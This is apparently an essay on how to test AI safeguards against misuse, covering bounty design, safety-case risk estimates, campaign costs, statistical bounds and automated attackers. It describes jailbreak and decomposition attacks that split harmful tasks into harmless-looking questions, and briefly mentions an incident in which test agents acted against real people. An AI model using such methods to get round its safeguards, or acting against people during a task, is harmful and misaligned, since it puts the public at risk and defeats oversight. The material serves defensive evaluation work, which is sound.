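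This process also keeps the developer from paying for repackaged public information. A biologist could bring a method from a textbook, get the model to repeat it in pieces, and submit the log as a completed pathway. If the baseline group could already do those steps, the biologist earns nothing for it. For the needed steps, graders should check that the model supplied the important details. Clymer and colleagues would similarly forbid red teamers from putting the target answer in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

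An expert can still cheat more subtly by asking questions that only someone who knew the answer would ask, and graders may not be able to detect this. Paying less for an expert's log until a beginner has completed the task with the same model's help would remove most of the incentive to cheat, but it would add the cost of another trial.

Someone outside the company should settle these disputes. OpenAI's April bounty put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible when the answers are dangerous, but it means a red teamer who thinks the company set the baseline unfairly can't ask the public to judge. The agreement could name an independent arbiter who is allowed to see the log.

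### Keeping the universal prize

A developer should keep its universal-jailbreak prize and add a completion prize. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading developers, Davies focuses on universal jailbreaks because they let people carry out harmful processes that need many interactions. In this respect, the two prizes have the same purpose.

Discovering a universal jailbreak could help more attackers than discovering how to split one task into harmless questions. Suppose 500 people with harmful aims find a universal jailbreak online, and it allows 2% of them to complete a task they otherwise couldn't. That is ten completed tasks, possibly in several domains, compared with one for someone who patiently splits up a single task. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used components from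 public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

A list of harmless-looking questions can spread online too. It would help only with the pathway it was written for, but following it would take less skill than writing it, and the developer might find it harder to block than a jailbreak. The completion prize could therefore include a bonus if a second person gets the same result by following the log.

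Barton-Cooper and Gleave are particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, but they also warn that more limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are dangerous. With two prizes, a developer doesn't have to decide in advance which kind of attack matters more. A team whose single prompt also completes a pathway should be able to win both.

### From red-team hours to a decision to deploy

A pass rule produces a completion rate, but a developer also has to decide whether that rate is low enough to release the model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces one way to decide, an example safety case by Clymer and his colleagues about a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

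The developer first measures how long red teamers take to fulfil requests from a fixed list. Red teamers learn when they would have been banned, but nobody is actually banned during the main test. For each of these bans, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The result is E(r), the total time an attacker loses to safeguards while getting r requests answered.

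Experts then estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given time with an unguarded model. If the attacker would make Q requests a day, r requests take r ÷ Q days. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards delay the attacker without changing what those requests achieve:

chance of success after r ÷ Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r ÷ Q days without them

The developer combines this with an estimate of how long attackers persist before giving up:

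yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, p(t) is the chance that an attacker who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model and deploys only if the remainder is below a threshold.

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that needs 60 answers, and each makes three requests a day. The attack takes 20 days with an unguarded model, 60 with a guarded model because the safeguards add 40 days, and 300 without any AI. Suppose also that 40% of attackers persist for 20 days, 10% for 60 and 1% for 300, and that everyone who persists long enough succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then 4 with the unguarded model, 1 with the guarded model and 0.1 with no model. The guarded model therefore adds 0.9 attacks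 per year, so a developer whose threshold is one additional attack per year can release it.

Testers who measured hours per completed pathway would avoid most of the conversion in the middle. They would measure p(t) directly, as the share of campaigns completed by time t. They would no longer have to assume that attackers send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model. That assumption fails when attackers use decomposition to avoid the requests that safeguards would block. The safety case lets red teamers split up a request and combine the answers, but they still have to fulfil requests from the developer's list.

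The change could reverse the decision. Suppose the red teamers in the example complete the whole task in 30 days by asking ordinary questions, and 25% of attackers would persist that long. The expected number of successful attacks would rise to 2.5 a year, of which the model adds 2.4, well above the threshold. The estimate could also fall if the answers don't fit together and attackers need months to repair them, in which case counting fulfilled requests would have overstated the danger.

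The developer has to account for unfinished campaigns when estimating how long the task takes. Suppose ten teams have 80 hours each, and two finish, after 50 and 70 hours. The completed campaigns average 60 hours, but the task doesn't take 60 hours, because the other eight teams needed more than 80 or would never have finished. The developer can report that 10% of teams finished by hour 50 and 20% by hour 70, but has no data after hour 80. The most persistent attackers would continue past that point, so experts would still have to estimate the completion rate there.

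The developer must also avoid adding E(r) to hours per completed pathway. Those hours already include time lost to refusals, and counting it twice would make the safeguards look better than they are. If the pathway ends in a written plan, the developer has to multiply by the chance that the attacker could carry it out and add the time that would take.

After release, the hypothetical developer keeps testing and allows itself a month to reduce a rising risk. Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if attackers could cause large-scale harm within days. Measuring how long attackers take to complete the whole task would show whether they could.

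Daily retraining on new jailbreaks may do little to stop an attacker who asks a series of permitted questions, so the developer might need the month to change its policy or restrict access.

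## What does such a test cost, and what can replace part of it?

Measuring how long attackers take to complete a pathway means paying people to spend that time. A campaign costs more than an automated per-query test for several reasons:

- Skilled people have to work for days or weeks, and most of them may fail.
- Each red teamer may need several accounts, with whatever payment methods and proof of identity the developer requires.
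- Experts have to read every assembled result that might work.
- A baseline group has to attempt the same task without the guarded model.
- The finished plans may be dangerous, so the tester needs secure computers and vetted staff.
- The developer has to repeat much of this after it updates the model.

In an invented budget, testing one pathway on one model costs $346,000. Twenty campaigns of 80 hours each, at $100 an hour, cost $160,000. A baseline group of 20 people working the same hours at $40 an hour adds $64,000. Grading adds $72,000 if three experts each spend four hours on each of the 40 results, at $150 an hour. Writing the pathway, opening accounts and storing the results securely add another $50,000.

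The second model is cheaper to test because the tester can reuse the pathway and the baseline results until better tools become available. The main costs are 20 new campaigns and their grading, which together come to about $200,000. Developers could save more by sharing a baseline group.

Even so, few public bodies could afford many of these tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has £360 million in government backing, while its US counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. At the invented price, the whole $10 million would pay for 28 first-time tests.

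### What the published figures cover

Most published figures cover only part of a campaign. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including in multi-step agent tasks.

| Source | Cost | What it bought |
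|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 | $58 | One universal jailbreak, on average, from a random search |
| Timm and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | The same |
| Timm and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 (calculated, not spent) | No universal jailbreak found |
| The Decoder, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak for cyber requests |
| Davies, one unnamed model | About 5 hours | A jailbreak for biological misuse (other harms took about 10 minutes) |
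| AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | About $10, and always under $60 | One attempt by an AI agent, with a limit of 50 million tokens |
| AI Security Institute, cloud security exercise | Under £150 | A five-step attack found by an AI model |

FAR.AI's figure of $58 per universal jailbreak is what its testers spent on using Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700. It excludes the cost of work by the people who built the attack toolkit, the experts who reviewed the harmful requests, and the five red teamers who labelled 600 responses to check the automated graders.

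*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average cost of $24 per jailbreak, over 63 jailbreaks, for cybersecurity requests to Grok 4.5. This average can be misleading because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also estimate that finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably would cost an attacker $206 if they first screen each attack on eight requests, or $954 if they run the full test on every attack. These estimates are higher partly because confirming reliability takes about 100 requests, and partly because many of the successful attacks were near-duplicates.

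The same study shows why testers pay for skilled people. One experienced red teamer assembled 500 attacks, and 77% of them were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from the same parts.

These figures can't show how long a determined crowd needs to get past a set of filters, or whether a model's advice helps beginners do the physical work. Answering the first question took the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's public challenge, and answering the second took the eight weeks of the laboratory trial.

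### Twenty failures leave a lot of doubt

Suppose 20 campaigns all fail. If each has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A developer could therefore spend $346,000, see no attacker finish, and still be unable to rule out that one attacker in seven would. Getting the upper bound on the success rate below 5% takes 59 campaigns with no successes. Getting it below 1% takes 299, which at $8,000 each would cost about $2.4 million before grading. If one of the 20 campaigns succeeds, the upper bound rises to 22%.

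FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 comes from the same kind of calculation. A thousand random attacks with no success put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try more than 300 attacks on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing an attack gives the minimum price. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found no working attack. A longer search that also failed would therefore raise the figure even if the safeguards stayed the same.

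Campaigns by the same person are not independent, because someone who misses an idea the first time will probably miss it again. A standard correction is

effective number of campaigns = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total, m is the number each person runs, and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If five people run four campaigns each and ρ is 0.5, the 20 campaigns are worth about eight, and the upper bound is roughly 31%. It is better to recruit 20 people for one campaign each, even though they will all need training.

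### Multiplying the steps

A cheaper method is to test each step separately and multiply the success rates, but the estimate has to account for retries, because real attackers can try again. If each try at a step succeeds 60% of the time, an attacker who gets one try per step has about an 8% chance of finishing five steps. With five tries per step, the chance of getting a given step right at least once is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and the chance of finishing all five steps is about 95%.

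Both calculations assume that tries and steps are independent. The table shows how much the answer changes under other assumptions, with the same 60% success rate for a single try.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One try per step, everything independent | 8% |
| Five tries per step, everything independent | 95% |
| Five tries per step, but anyone who fails a step once will always fail it | 8% |
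| One try per step, and the same people succeed at every step | 60% |
| Five tries per step, but the attacker can't tell which answers are right and goes with the majority | 15% |
| Up to five tries per step, but each failure is a refusal and the third one brings a ban | 42% |

Repeated tries help less than the formula implies if the model doesn't know the answer, a filter always blocks the subject, or the attacker can't check the answers. So 95% may be about right for someone attacking a network, who can check them, but the figure for someone writing a weapon plan, who can't, may be closer to 15%.

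The formula can also understate the danger. Some people are better at getting help from a model, and they will tend to succeed at every step. Multiplying averages treats each step as if a new person attempted it, so it misses skilled attackers who would finish the whole task. But the real figure could also be below 8% if individually correct answers don't work together.

A few complete campaigns would show which assumptions are most accurate, and the tester could then adjust the estimates from the cheaper tests. It also helps to give whoever attempts step 3 another red teamer's real notes from step 2, including any mistakes. If everyone starts each step from a perfect answer to the previous one, early errors can't affect later work.

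### Testing only the hardest step

No group of attackers can finish a task more often than it completes the hardest step. If that step takes eight hours and a full campaign takes 80, testers can make 200 attempts at the step in the time 20 campaigns would take. If all 200 fail, the upper bound on the step's success rate is 1.5%, and the same bound applies to the whole task.

Testing a single step is probably the best value when the safeguards are strong. It is less useful when attackers complete the step, because they might still fail elsewhere, and the tester has to pay for complete campaigns to find out.

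The bound also depends on choosing the right step, because attackers can finish the task without completing that step if there is a route around it. The hardest step for one model may be easy for the next, so the tester must recheck the choice after each large improvement. A fresh account also lacks the history that can change how safeguards respond, by making a request look innocent or revealing what the attacker is building.

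### Automated attackers

At the AI Security Institute's average of $10 per run, 299 runs would cost about $3,000, roughly a thousandth of what the human campaigns would cost. If all of them failed, the upper bound would be 1%, but only for that agent with that token limit. Repeated runs of one agent tend to miss the same approaches, so 299 failures may mean only that it never tries the right one.

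The limit matters because the institute found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 20% to 50% takes six doublings, or 64 times as many tokens, and the $10 run becomes a $640 run. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on two simulated networks, found no budget at which progress levelled off. An automated test that finds nothing at $10 therefore can't rule out that an attacker who spends $1,000 would succeed.

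A safeguard test also needs a second model to play the attacker and respond to refusals, because these runs measured only capability. Timm and colleagues left out automated attacks that adapt to the target because of their expense, although they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. A cheaper automated test without adaptive attacks is thus least informative about the best-guarded systems.

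A successful attack is more useful than a failed one, because interpreting it doesn't require a statistical bound. In a security exercise on its own research platform, the AI Security Institute used AI models to look for configuration mistakes. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data through five linked steps, which the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. The institute spent less than £1,000 on tokens for the whole project, which excludes the engineers' time but is still very little for a working attack.

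Using automated attackers adds work, because the tester has to contain them. The incident in which agents acted against real people and organisations arose from 122 runs that the AI Security Institute (AISI) made to compare two simulated networks. In October 2026, AISI described the security changes it had since made to its evaluations and said that work remained. Automation saves less on biological tasks, because experts still have to judge whether a plan would work.

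### Grading old transcripts again

Developers already have logs from bounties and earlier red-teaming. Without running a new attack, a grader could reread them to check whether any participant's answers, taken together, complete a pathway. Software can do some of the searching. AISI's open-source tools Inspect Scout and Transect help evaluators analyse long transcripts and decide which parts to examine closely.

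A completed pathway in the old logs is a real finding, but the absence of one proves little because the participants were working for a different prize. The logs also contain an old model's answers. A tester can send the same questions to a new model, but the original attacker chose each question after reading the previous answer, and a better answer might have led to different questions.

Old logs are more reliable for testing a new monitor. The developer can run the monitor on the logs of a campaign known to have succeeded and see at which step it would have raised an alarm.

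Regrading can introduce bias. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels, the two disagreed on 84 of 600 responses. Reviewers rechecked those 84 without seeing either verdict and reversed 18 of the human labels, which lowered the graders' measured rate of missed jailbreaks from 28.5% to 23.6%. Rechecking only the disagreements was a sensible use of expert time, but it can only make the automated graders look better, because any error that both sides made stays hidden. A tester who regrades old transcripts should also recheck a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

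### Stopping early

Some tests continue long after the answer is clear. The AI Security Institute's free tool optstop ends an evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, or when more data no longer improves its precision. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool on evaluations with about 200 questions and ten repeats of each. Optstop would have cut between 57% and 97% of the trials while barely changing the scores.

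This tool is poorly suited to completion tests. In Pilditch's experiment, pass-or-fail scoring saved less on average than continuous scoring (73% against 95%), because a pass or fail gives less information. Rare successes are a bigger problem. In simulated data where 0.65% of attempts succeeded, the tool without its safeguard stopped after 120 of 2,000 trials and overestimated the success rate fourfold. With the recommended safeguard, which requires more data when successes are rare, it ran for 910 trials and its estimate was much closer to the true rate.

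Twenty campaigns are far too few for optstop's precision rule to take effect. The experiment required a 97% interval no more than five percentage points wide. That would take 68 campaigns if every one failed, or about 350 campaigns with the safeguard, by a simplified calculation that treats every success rate as equally likely at the start.

The tool could still save money on automated tests of single steps, and the tester could spend the savings on campaigns. Repeats of one question may be correlated, as campaigns by one person are, so the results can look more precise than they are. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying the tool on a finished evaluation first, then running it in the background without letting it stop any tests.

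A simpler rule works for the campaigns themselves. If the developer has agreed that two completions out of 20 would be a failure, the tester can stop at the second one. This saves no money when the safeguards are good, but when they are bad, it avoids spending $100,000 to confirm it.

### Which tests to run, and when

In a reasonable programme, the developer would run per-query tests on every release, along with automated attacks on the steps that matter. These are cheap and would catch an accidentally broken filter. Before a major release, the developer would add human attempts at the hardest step. If any succeeded, or if the model had improved a great deal, the developer would pay for complete campaigns.

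Whether a release counts as "major" should depend on what has changed, whatever the developer calls it. The AI Security Institute found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, with the same name, completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Developers should therefore run a completion test when a new version does much better on capability tests, and when they add a tool, loosen the policy on permitted requests, or change account monitoring.

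A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 models in *Proprietary Problems* and found that turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. A developer who turned reasoning off to save money could undo much of a model's protection without releasing a new version.

Between completion tests, the developer would mostly miss weaknesses that appear only over a long interaction. Cisco found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time in a single turn and 24.68% over several turns. For Gemini 3 Pro the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, but for Nova Lite it fell by 35 points, so a developer can't estimate the multi-turn rate by scaling up the single-turn score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's tracker also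 showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

The developer could also fail to notice that a repair didn't work. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Repeating the successful campaign against the repaired system costs far less than running a new set of 20, and should be routine.

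A new downloadable model may be better at planning and at splitting a task into harmless questions, which would let attackers get more out of a guarded model that hasn't changed. No release by the developer would trigger a test in that case, so the developer should also run completion tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, and sooner if a much stronger downloadable model appears.
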